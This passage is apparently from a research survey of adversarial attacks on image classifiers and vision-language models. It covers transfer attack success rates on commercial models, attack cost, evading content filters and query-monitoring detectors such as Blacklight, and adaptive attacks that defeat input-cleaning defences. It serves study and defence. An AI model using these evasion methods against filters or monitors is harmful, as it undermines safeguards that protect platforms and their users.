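Ten uncorrelated crops reduce the variance to a tenth of its original value, but ten crops with a correlation of 0.2 reduce it only to 0.28, so using more crops has diminishing returns. The new attack also uses a different set of CLIP models and a few extra pictures similar to the target picture. The last column of the table adds two more surrogates, one of them a small vision-language model.

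| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, two more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |

These figures are for $\epsilon = 16/255$ and the same threshold of 0.3. In tests with various step sizes, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 90% to 100% of images for Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7. The attack was less successful with smaller budgets. At 8/255, it succeeded on 44% to 51% of images for the GPT-6 models, and at 4/255 no attack in the study succeeded on more than 20% of images for them.

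The ranking of providers has reversed since 2025. OpenAI's models were the easiest to mislead and are now the hardest, while Anthropic's went from hardest to among the easiest. The original M-Attack's success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Sonnet 5.5. A new image component that happens to resemble CLIP more closely could explain that rise, so the reversal doesn't establish that OpenAI's training improved and Anthropic's got worse.

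Results from another group also suggest that the ranking depends on the attack. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) presents a CLIP-based attack that succeeded on 80% of images for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54% for GPT-4o, again with a budget of 16/255. Li, Zhao and colleagues found the opposite order on the same two models. The success criteria may differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a model that was more robust regardless of the attack should have ranked higher in both studies.

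The 2026 figures are less precise than they look. Zhao and colleagues report three different results for each model in what appears to be the same setup, with 60%, 68% and 69% for GPT-6 Astra and 58%, 72% and 76% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. They also tested their own attack, and on only 100 image pairs. A rival group's attack, which they ran using its published code, succeeded on 98% of images for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so that model's weakness isn't specific to their method.

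Other recent papers are less positive about existing attacks. In *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that these attacks overfit to one model or prompt and fail on others. In *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026) say that they often transfer poorly or leave visible traces. Both teams introduce new attacks, so they have a reason to stress the faults of old ones. But the tests by Zhao and colleagues support their criticism for some methods, since two of the attacks compared never exceeded 3% on the three models in the table.

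### The effect of shared training data

Many studies of transfer train the surrogate on the same data as the target, which makes the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice. Suya and colleagues sort attacks by how much the attacker's data overlaps with the target's, and find that complete overlap is the most studied setting for attacks without queries. A company that labels its own images rarely publishes them, so a real attacker would usually have similar data at best.

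Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, tested what happens without this advantage. They trained each model on half of a dataset, so they could vary the shared portion from none to all without changing the amount of training data. They also varied how many classes the two models had in common. Both models had the same architecture, which still gave the attacker some advantage.

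When the models shared less data, the attack could be much less successful, but more overlap didn't reliably make it stronger, and the pattern varied between datasets. This is evidence against a simple version of the decision-boundary explanation. It also means an attacker who knows roughly how much data the models share still can't predict whether an attack will work.

A perturbation may fail to transfer if the attacker doesn't know the target's classes. For example, if the surrogate has separate classes for two dog breeds, the perturbation may only change its prediction from one breed to the other, which causes no error in a target that has one class for both. Richards and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly hiding a random selection of the surrogate's classes while computing the perturbation, then averaging the results, so that the perturbation couldn't depend on any one wrong class.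 They report that this made transfer more predictable and gave the attacker a dependable lower estimate of the success rate.

None of this undermines the results on commercial models, because those attackers didn't know the training data. They may still have benefited from overlap, since CLIP learned from captioned pictures collected from the web, and commercial models probably learned from many of the same ones. Suya and colleagues count a public model trained on data like the target's as a hidden form of shared data. The results on commercial models may therefore be a poor guide to systems trained on private medical scans or malware samples, where an attacker can't download anything like CLIP.

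### Combining transfer with queries

An attacker who can query the target can combine the two approaches in a hybrid attack, which uses a surrogate to reduce the number of queries. Some hybrid attacks start the search from an adversarial input made on the surrogate, and some use the surrogate's gradients to decide which changes to try. Others retrain the surrogate on the target's outputs as they arrive.

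Suya and colleagues tested a simple hybrid. They made adversarial images using four surrogate models, sent them to the target and ran Square Attack only on those that failed. A more elaborate method from an earlier paper used the same surrogates.

| Attack | Average queries | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 2,317 | 100% |
| Earlier hybrid method | 1,242 | 97.7% |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 117 | 100% |

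An average of 117 queries would result if about 95% of the images worked on the first try and the others took 2,317 queries each. The images that don't transfer are probably harder than average, so the share that worked on the first try may have been even higher.

Square Attack needs probabilities, but the transfer step doesn't, because a label is enough to show whether an image worked. The attacker could use a label-only attack such as RayS on the images that failed. If 90% of the images transferred and the others were no harder than usual, the average for RayS on ResNet-50 would fall from 574 queries to about 58. This calculated figure hasn't been tested, and there is little direct evidence for the label-only version, because the attacks in the survey by Suya and colleagues that combine queries with a ready-made surrogate all assume access to the full probabilities. Still, the calculation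 suggests that the limit of 100 queries considered earlier would offer much less protection when a good surrogate exists.

### When no good surrogate exists

The best protection against transfer is a target that differs from every model the attacker can get. Li, Zhao and colleagues found an example by accident when they removed the CLIP model with 32-pixel patches from their ensemble of three surrogates. The attack's success rate fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. Success on Claude therefore depended almost entirely on that one surrogate.

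A provider could try to make other models' gradients poor substitutes for its own by training its image component on private data instead of adapting a public one. That wouldn't be enough if the model answers unlimited queries, because an attacker could then train a copy, at least for simple tasks. The provider would also find it hard to verify that the defence works, because it can't test its model against every surrogate an attacker might find, and the choice of surrogate can change the result greatly. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Zhao and colleagues succeeded with 6% of images using two public CLIP models with 14-pixel patches, and with 70% using two with 32-pixel patches.

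## What does an attack on a live service cost, and can the provider obstruct it?

Sending 1,000 queries to a commercial image classifier costs about a dollar, so price alone would stop few of the attacks described so far. The risk of getting caught may deter more attackers, because a platform that blocks an image may also suspend the account that uploaded it. Providers can also monitor queries for signs of an attack, or alter the probabilities they return. But researchers have defeated the best-known monitors with adaptive attacks, and altering the probabilities doesn't hinder an attacker who uses only the label.

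### Price and time

*Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2025) gives a price of around $1 per 1,000 requests, using Google Cloud Vision as its example, and a response time of 0.5 to 2 seconds. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar price of $1 to $1.50 for Clarifai, Google and Microsoft. At these rates, an attacker who sends 1,000 queries one after another pays about a dollar and waits 8 to 33 minutes. A model on the attacker's own graphics processor could answer them all in under ten seconds.

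The table applies Wu and colleagues' figures to query counts from earlier sections.

| Attack on an ImageNet classifier | Attacker sees | Queries | Price | Time, one query at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, untargeted | Probabilities | 73 (average) | 7 cents | 37 seconds to 2.4 minutes |
| RayS, untargeted | Label | 574 (average) | 57 cents | 5 to 19 minutes |
| NES, targeted | Probabilities | 11,550 (median) | $12 | 1.6 to 6.4 hours |
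| NES, targeted | Label | 2.7 million (median) | $2,700 | 16 to 63 days |

For an untargeted attack, hiding the probabilities adds about 50 cents to the bill. Only the early label-only version of NES is expensive.

Attackers can save time by sending queries in parallel, and Wu and colleagues have published software for this. The time saved depends on the attack. In Square Attack, each query depends on the reply to the previous one. Label-only NES sends 2,500 independent queries per step, so its 2.7 million queries make up only 1,080 steps. If a service answered 2,500 queries at once, the attack would take between 9 and 36 minutes instead of weeks, though it would still cost $2,700. A limit on requests per minute would prevent this speedup.

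Wu and colleagues consider these attacks a limited practical threat because making several adversarial images could take hours. The delay is a much greater obstacle for an attacker who needs thousands of images than for one who needs a single image.

### Why attacks work better in the laboratory

The query counts in the table are probably too low for a live service. Researchers usually run attacks on a local model and add the perturbation directly to the numbers that enter the network. Someone attacking a live service has to submit an image file, which the service decodes and resizes before the model processes it. Wu and colleagues identify three ways in which this makes laboratory attacks easier:

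- Many services accept images as JPEG files. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can include part of the perturbation.
- A laboratory attack works on an image that already has the model's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Real photographs are usually larger, so the attacker has more pixel values to search and may not know what size the service will reduce them to.
- Attack code can produce pixel values below 0 or above 255. A local model accepts them without an error, but an image service doesn't.

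They found such problems in the published tests of SimBA, Square Attack and the Bandits Attack, a successor to NES that reuses information from earlier steps. They then ran all three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and at most 1,000 queries per image. They attacked local models in the usual way and also sent image files to what they call cloud APIs.

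The Bandits Attack was much less successful through the API. Some resizing methods use only a fraction of the original pixels. If a service shrinks a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224 and computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones, it uses about 200,000 of the million pixels. Changing the others doesn't affect the output, so the attacker measures a slope of zero there. Square Attack also succeeded less often and needed more queries.

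SimBA succeeded only about 5% of the time in both settings, probably because of the perturbation budget. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, it can change a pixel value by only a quarter of the step used in its original tests. If it changes one value at a time, 1,000 queries allow about 700 updates, which move the image a straight-line distance of about 1.3, compared with the 5 allowed in the earlier example. SimBA's result is therefore weak evidence about live services.

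The "cloud API" that Wu and colleagues attacked was almost certainly DeepAPI, a service they describe building themselves, which offers three standard research classifiers. They don't name a commercial service as the target. Running three attacks on 1,000 images with 1,000 queries per image could take 3 million queries, which would have cost about $3,000 at commercial prices.

The researchers ran familiar models on their own service, so they could isolate the effect of file handling. But the test can't show how well a commercial model would resist the same attacks, or how much a provider's monitoring would add. The attacks also weren't adapted to the resizing. An attacker who guessed the model's input size could design a perturbation that survives resizing, so the lower success rates don't show how well a determined attacker would do.

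### The cost of being caught

Companies that sell image classification charge the same for every query. A social network that filters uploads charges nothing, but it may punish users whose images it blocks. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

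where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries and $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the filter classifies as forbidden. The cost of sending any query is $c_0$, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

Ordinary label-only attacks do badly by this measure. On ResNet-50, RayS needed a median of 328 queries to reach a budget of 8/255, and 244 of them returned the original class, which the researchers counted as flagged. HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries, 1,789 of them flagged. Many of the flagged queries come from binary search, in which about half the test images fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

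An attacker can avoid most of these flags by searching from one side only, starting with an image that passes the filter and moving it towards the forbidden one in small steps until the filter flags it. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which someone can drop an egg without breaking it. A person with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

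Suppose the attacker divides the path into 1,000 steps. Binary search takes about ten queries, about five of which are flagged. Going one step at a time takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. The attacker can also go 32 steps at a time until the first flag, then one step at a time within that stretch, which takes at most about 64 queries, with two flagged.

This worked well for RayS. On three test tasks, the modified attack reached a budget of 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but it needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries overall. The trade-off was much worse for attacks that minimise straight-line distance. A modified HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed at least 350 times as many queries in total.

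Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of nudity and adult content, which gives better evidence about live services than DeepAPI. The detector rates each image from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. They used 200 images and submitted valid image files, so they couldn't change a pixel value by less than 1/255. The original RayS reached a median perturbation of 32/255 after 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. To reach the same median, the modified version needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged.

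The perturbations were noticeable but didn't hide what the images showed. They were four times as large as those RayS needed on ResNet-50, which supports Wu and colleagues' point that laboratory tests make attacks look easier than they are.

At a dollar per 1,000 queries, the modified attack would cost about 31 cents. On a social network, the attacker would mainly need accounts. In 2023 Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore estimate that an attacker would need about 12 accounts for the modified attack and 25 for the original.

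They estimate that one flagged query costs as much as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. Platforms reveal little about how they filter content, so this is an educated guess based on published rules, such as Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day.

An attacker who focuses only on avoiding flags can also end up needing more accounts. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, calculate that the modified HopSkipJump sends about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If a platform suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries would get 10 accounts suspended. With a limit of 2,400 posts a day per account, the unflagged queries would require about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one each time the limit was reached.

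Their attack instead adjusts the search to the cost of each query. If a flagged query costs $c^*$ times as much as an unflagged one, the attack tests the point $1/(c^*+1)$ of the way from the unflagged image to the flagged one. This is the midpoint when the costs are equal, as in binary search, and a tenth of the way when a flagged query costs nine times as much. At a cost ratio of 1,000, binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this method.

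An attacker can also change how HopSkipJump estimates a direction, by moving the image slightly off the boundary, into the region that passes, before adding noise. Fewer noisy copies are then flagged, and the attacker gives the flagged copies more weight in the estimate. The combined method reduced total cost by up to 40% compared with earlier attacks in some settings.

Score-based attacks usually start from the forbidden image itself, so nearly every query is flagged until the attack succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues call them "blatantly non-stealthy" for this reason. But a short search still produces few flags. Square Attack took a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50, or about ten flags, compared with 244 for RayS at a somewhat tighter budget. Returning probabilities would therefore still help someone attacking a filter. A transfer attack produces even fewer flags, because the attacker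 sends nothing to the filter until the image is finished.

### What attackers have done in practice

There is little evidence that criminals use any of these methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. NIST's figure of 4,600, quoted earlier, may count only some of the 9,000 samples.

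This sample can't rule out more sophisticated attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one such commercial detector works. It compares a web page with the real pages of well-known brands, then treats the page as phishing if the model is confident that it imitates a brand, and as harmless if confidence is low. Only pages in between go to human analysts. An attacker who optimised a page well enough to produce a low confidence would never appear in the analysts' queue. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

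Draganovic and colleagues received mostly poorly made evasive pages. The researchers showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Participants easily recognised some pages as fake, but the best ones deceived most of them, including IT experts. A page that phishers have altered to pass the detector must therefore still persuade a person, and $\epsilon$ is a poor measure of whether it will.

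Some deployed systems also give attackers very little feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The first is meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries. The filter's decision depends on more than one layer and isn't returned immediately, so an attacker may not know which change worked, or whether any did. Withholding an immediate label restricts the attacker much more than hiding probabilities does.

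A skilled person may also need few queries. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past detectors they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team, which submitted first, used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that measuring an attack's effort in queries leaves out the attacker's skill and working time.

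Later evidence supports this. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected about 451,000 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, ran them through seven detectors and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Many of the evasions were simple, such as removing logos or login forms, changing a logo's colours, or writing "facebook" in capitals.

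Ji and colleagues had retrained these research detectors themselves, so the phishers weren't necessarily trying to evade them. A page may have had no logo because its maker didn't bother to add one.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade network intrusion detection. It relies on that earlier work and doesn't extend the search to recent years. It explains that such attacks would be difficult in this field because outsiders can't query the detector and the measurements it uses constrain one another.

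Reports of "real-world" attacks should also be read with some caution. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics carried out some of them on production systems without malice, and that it isn't clear who else would want to. Criminals have little reason to pay for thousands of queries while crude methods such as removing a logo still work, though that might change if a filter reliably stopped those methods.

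### Recognising an attack from its queries

Query-based attacks send many nearly identical inputs, which honest users rarely do. Stateful detection exploits this by comparing each new query with earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, argues that this comparison gives defenders an advantage they lack when judging each input separately.

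Their detector uses a neural network trained to turn similar-looking images into similar lists of numbers. It then calculates the average distance between a new query's list and the 50 closest lists from the same account. If that distance is too small, the provider bans the account.

*Blacklight* (2020) uses a faster comparison that doesn't depend on accounts. Feng and colleagues describe the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

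1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 on the scale of 0 to 255. Faint noise leaves most of the rounded values unchanged.
2. Divide the result into runs of 50 values for an ImageNet photograph, and compute a hash of each run. A hash is a short code that changes completely if any value in the run changes.
3. Keep 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Compare the fingerprint with those of all earlier queries, whoever sent them. If at least half of the hashes match an earlier fingerprint, reject the query.

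Finding a match takes no longer as the number of stored queries grows, so the method can handle millions of them. The provider empties the store about once a day. According to Feng and colleagues, Blacklight's creators estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

The Blacklight paper reported an attack success rate of 0% for a wide range of attacks, and Feng and colleagues reproduced this with ordinary versions of six attacks on three image datasets. Rotating, shifting or zooming each query to disguise it rarely helped. The main exception was Square Attack, which succeeded on 14% to 33% of images when its queries were disguised, usually after two queries. Its initial stripes were probably enough to make the model misclassify these images before the attack had sent any queries that Blacklight could match.

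But an attacker can also learn about the detector from every rejection, and Feng and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that does this. The attacker sends copies of an image with different strengths of noise and records which ones the service rejects. A binary search then finds the weakest noise that the service mostly accepts. The attacker uses noise of that strength for the rest of the attack and replaces any query that the service still rejects. The same procedure sets the size of each step and the precision of the search for the boundary.

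The table shows the results against Blacklight on 100 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 100,000 queries. SurFree is a label-only attack that searches random directions without estimating a gradient.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Goal | Ordinary success | Adaptive success | Average queries, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Probabilities | Targeted | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | Probabilities | Untargeted | 0% | 84% | 173 |
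| SurFree | Label | Untargeted | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Targeted | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Untargeted | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

The adaptive attacks were affordable. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight raised the number of queries needed for a successful NES attack from about 900 to 1,500, which added less than a dollar to the cost. The largest cost increase, for a targeted HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet, was about $18.

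Hiding the probabilities and monitoring queries may protect better together than either does alone. With Blacklight monitoring queries, targeted attacks on ImageNet succeeded on every image when the attacker saw probabilities, and on half when the attacker saw only labels. But on a dataset of celebrity faces, a label-only attack related to HopSkipJump succeeded on 93% of images, with an average of 8,931 queries.

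**Multiple accounts.** An attacker can evade the 2019 detector more simply by opening new accounts, because the detector compares only queries from the same account. Feng and colleagues estimate that Square Attack would need 2 accounts on average, SurFree 3 and HopSkipJump 21. Blacklight avoids this weakness by pooling all users' queries, but honest users can then trigger it together, for example if many upload the same popular picture.

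Providers can make a detector flag less similar queries, but it will then reject more legitimate ones. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so that 30% of the hashes were enough for a match, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images. For a service with a million legitimate queries a day, that would mean 9,000 wrongly rejected instead of 2,000. Every adaptive attack still succeeded on more than 63% of images, because the attacks automatically switched to less similar queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how often a general class of these detectors can catch attacks at a given rate of false alarms.

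Other repairs also failed. Feng and colleagues tried two other ways of fingerprinting images, and the adaptive NES attack still succeeded on at least 96% of them. When Blacklight was combined with another detector, Square Attack still succeeded 95% of the time. A provider could hide the detection by returning a random label instead of a rejection. But then someone who sent the same unaltered photograph twice might get a wrong label, which is the failure the defence should prevent.

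Stateful detection might work better alongside penalties for flagged queries. An attacker who approaches the boundary in 1,000 small steps to avoid flags sends a long series of nearly identical images, which Blacklight is designed to catch. Larger steps make the images less similar but locate the boundary less precisely. Debenedetti and colleagues don't account for such detectors in their counts, which therefore don't show how much this trade-off would hurt an attacker.

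The same idea should work against attacks on text, because their queries often differ by a single word. Feng and colleagues report that Blacklight's creators claim perfect detection of TextFooler on film reviews.

None of this stops a transfer attack, because the attacker submits a single finished image and the service has no earlier queries to match it against. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore proposed combining their detector with separate defences against transfer.

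### Altering the scores

A provider can return less accurate probabilities instead of hiding them. Bhagoji and colleagues' rounding test, described earlier, showed that this can hinder an attacker who doesn't adapt.

Random noise has a similar weakness, because an attacker can average it out. In the earlier example of NES, the attacker had to tell a probability of 0.012 from one of 0.009. If the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every reply, the noise in the difference between two replies has a standard deviation of 0.014, nearly five times the 0.003 gap the attacker is trying to detect. Sending each query $n$ times and averaging the replies reduces this standard deviation to $0.014/\sqrt{n}$. Sending each query 89 times reduces it to 0.0015, half the gap, but the comparison then takes 178 queries instead of 2.

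NES doesn't need to measure each difference that accurately, since it averages over many noise patterns, and stronger patterns would produce larger differences. A provider could return the same noise whenever someone repeats an image, but the attacker could then change one pixel slightly to get a fresh value. Similarly, Feng and colleagues point out that if a detector replies with random labels or noisy scores, an adaptive attacker could study the distribution of the replies to work out which ones are random.

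A provider can also distort the scores to mislead the attacker's search. Suppose it divides probabilities into bands 0.1 wide and reverses the order within each band, reporting 0.58 as 0.52 and 0.52 as 0.58. An attacker who lowers the true probability from 0.58 to 0.52 sees the reported value rise, and so undoes a helpful change. SimBA, which takes small steps, could get stuck this way. Honest users would see errors of less than 0.1, and a threshold at a multiple of 0.1 would still work.

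An attacker can still get past the distortion by taking larger steps. If a change lowers the true probability from 0.58 to 0.42, the reported value also falls, from 0.52 to 0.48. An attacker who knows the rule can also reverse it, because each reported value corresponds to exactly one true value. To prevent this, the provider would have to discard information, for example by also rounding the scores, which would make them less useful to honest customers.

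None of these changes affects label-only attacks, as long as the provider returns correct labels. Rounding, noise and reversed bands alter the scores but don't move the decision boundary, so RayS would need exactly as many queries as before. Altering the scores therefore can't protect a service better than hiding them, which added about 50 cents to the cost of an untargeted attack.

A model can also produce uninformative scores without anyone planning it. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.9 are right. Many models are overconfident, and extreme overconfidence can make a model look robust.

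If the provider multiplies all the logits of the film-review classifier from the earlier example by 20, every label stays the same because the largest logit is still the largest. The probability of "positive" for "The film was a delightful surprise" rises from 0.94 to almost exactly 1. Removing "delightful" used to lower it to 0.71, but now it still rounds to 1.000000. An attacker who removes each word in turn sees the same probability every time, so TextFooler and BERT-Attack can't rank the words or choose between synonyms.

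The classifier still makes all the same mistakes. It still labels "The film was a pleasant shock" as negative, but with a probability of 99.9% instead of 59%. Defensive distillation, described earlier, had the same flaw.

A tester who can see the logits can divide them by 20 and rerun the original attack. An outsider who receives only rounded scores can switch to a label-only attack such as LBA. Developers who test such a classifier only with score-based attacks will record a high robust accuracy, even though the model is as easy to mislead as before.

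## Does cleaning the input remove the attack?

Cleaning an input removes most adversarial perturbations if the attacker didn't expect it, but an attacker who knows about the cleaning can usually design a perturbation that survives it. In 2017 the best image transformations kept accuracy on ImageNet photographs above 60% under attack. Within months, an attack that took the transformations into account reduced it to 0%. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, clean inputs better, but newer attacks have shown them to be much less robust than first reported. All these attackers had the model's weights. Cleaning is harder to defeat for an attacker who sees only the model's output labels, at least until they work out what the cleaning step does.

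### Removing bad training examples

Data cleansing can also mean removing faulty examples from the training data, which is the right remedy for poisoning. If someone has planted a backdoor, deleting the poisoned examples and retraining makes the trigger useless.

There is little evidence that cleaning also protects against ordinary adversarial inputs, and most of it concerns wrong labels. *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) identifies mislabelled training data as one cause of vulnerability. A large network can memorise every training example. If one photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", the network will answer "dog" for that photograph and probably for images very close to it. An attacker who starts with a picture of a similar cat then needs only a small change to get the answer "dog". Correcting the label removes this source of error.

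Correcting wrong labels leaves the other causes in place. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few wrong labels, yet the attacks described earlier misled undefended classifiers on nearly every image. The many tiny changes that Goodfellow and colleagues described would add up even if every label were correct.

### Simple changes to an image

An adversarial perturbation is faint and precisely arranged, while the object in the picture is neither. A transformation that discards fine detail or moves the image slightly might therefore destroy the perturbation and leave the object recognisable. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet:

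- **Reduced colour depth** rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels.
- **JPEG compression** describes small blocks of the image as sums of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern.
- **Cropping and rescaling** takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels, enlarges them to 224 by 224 and averages the model's predictions. This changes where the perturbation falls and how large it is.
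- **Total variance minimisation** drops about half of the pixels at random and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits the rest.
- **Image quilting** rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from a database of a million patches of clean photographs. None of the attacker's own pixels reach the classifier, although they still influence which patches the method picks.

Rounding pixel values protects less than one might expect. If values from 0 to 255 are rounded to eight evenly spaced levels, the levels are about 36 apart. When an attacker raises a pixel value by 8, the rounded value stays the same about 78% of the time, assuming pixel values are spread evenly. In the other 22% of cases it rises by about 36. The average change is still 8, so on average rounding does not weaken the attack against a linear classifier.

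Guo and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on transformed images and attacked it with four gradient-based methods. The attacker had the retrained network's weights but didn't know that images would be transformed before reaching it. On average, the L2 norm of the perturbation was 6% of the image's. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four attacks.

| Transformation | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
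|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | 65.4% | 41.1% to 49.5% |
| Total variance minimisation | 66.3% | 31.4% to 48.4% |
| Image quilting | 69.7% | 30.5% to 39.6% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, so the transformations lower that accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points even without an attack. Guo and colleagues show the results for JPEG compression and reduced colour depth only in plots, and call both weak defences in this setting.

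Feature squeezing, introduced by Xu, Evans and Qi in the same year, uses such transformations to detect attacks. It runs the classifier on the original input and on a simplified copy, for example one with fewer colours, then compares the two sets of probabilities. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.52 for the original and "cat" 0.90 for the copy, the system rejects the image. This needs no retraining and barely affects clean images that pass the check. However, *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) found that an attacker who knows about the check can get past it with little distortion.

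Guo and colleagues thought the strongest cleaning steps would be random and non-differentiable, because an attacker couldn't compute a gradient through them.

### Getting a gradient through the cleaning step

When a cleaning step $g$ runs before the classifier $f$, an attacker using PGD needs the gradient of $f(g(x))$. If $g$ rounds pixel values, a tiny change to the input $x$ usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A score-based attack has the same problem when the model returns only a label, because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the label.

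Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, solved this with an approximation. A cleaned image must look much like the original or the classifier couldn't recognise it, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker runs the real cleaning step when computing the model's answer. When working backwards to get the gradient, the attacker pretends that the step did nothing:

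$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original one. Suppose a pixel has the value 122, which rounds to 109 with eight levels, and the gradient at the cleaned image points towards a higher value. With steps of 2, the pixel moves to 124, 126 and then 128. The cleaned value stays at 109 until the third step, when it jumps to 146. The true gradient is zero at every step, so PGD would never have moved the pixel if it had used that gradient.

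The approximate gradient is slightly wrong each time, so the attack may need more steps. The attack must also still run the real cleaning step in the forward pass and use the approximation only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes against some defences, the attack became much weaker or failed.

Random cleaning needs another method, because a perturbation that works for one random crop may fail for the next. The attacker looks for one that works on average over the transformations $t$ that the defence might draw. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

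$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right].$$

At each step, the attacker draws several random transformations, computes a gradient for each and moves the input in the average direction. The attacker only needs to know the range of transformations the defence draws from, not which one it will draw.

Athalye and colleagues used the two methods, separately or together, against defences from a leading 2018 conference. The table includes four defences that alter the input before classification. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a code for which of several thresholds it exceeds. PixelDefend uses a generative model to look for the most probable image close to the input.

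| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Against the transformations of Guo and colleagues, a targeted attack succeeded on every image with perturbations only about 1% as long as the image, a sixth of the size in the earlier comparison. The researchers who proposed the random resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Such an attack worked even when Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the model gave the wrong answer all ten times they tested it.

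Nine defences presented at the conference were claimed, without proof, to resist an attacker who has the model's weights. Seven of them relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless. Six of those seven failed completely and the other failed partially. Some of the defences' original test results already contained signs of misleading gradients, such as a gradient-based attack doing worse than a transfer attack, which uses images prepared on another model. For thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under the gradient-based attack and 67% under the transfer attack.

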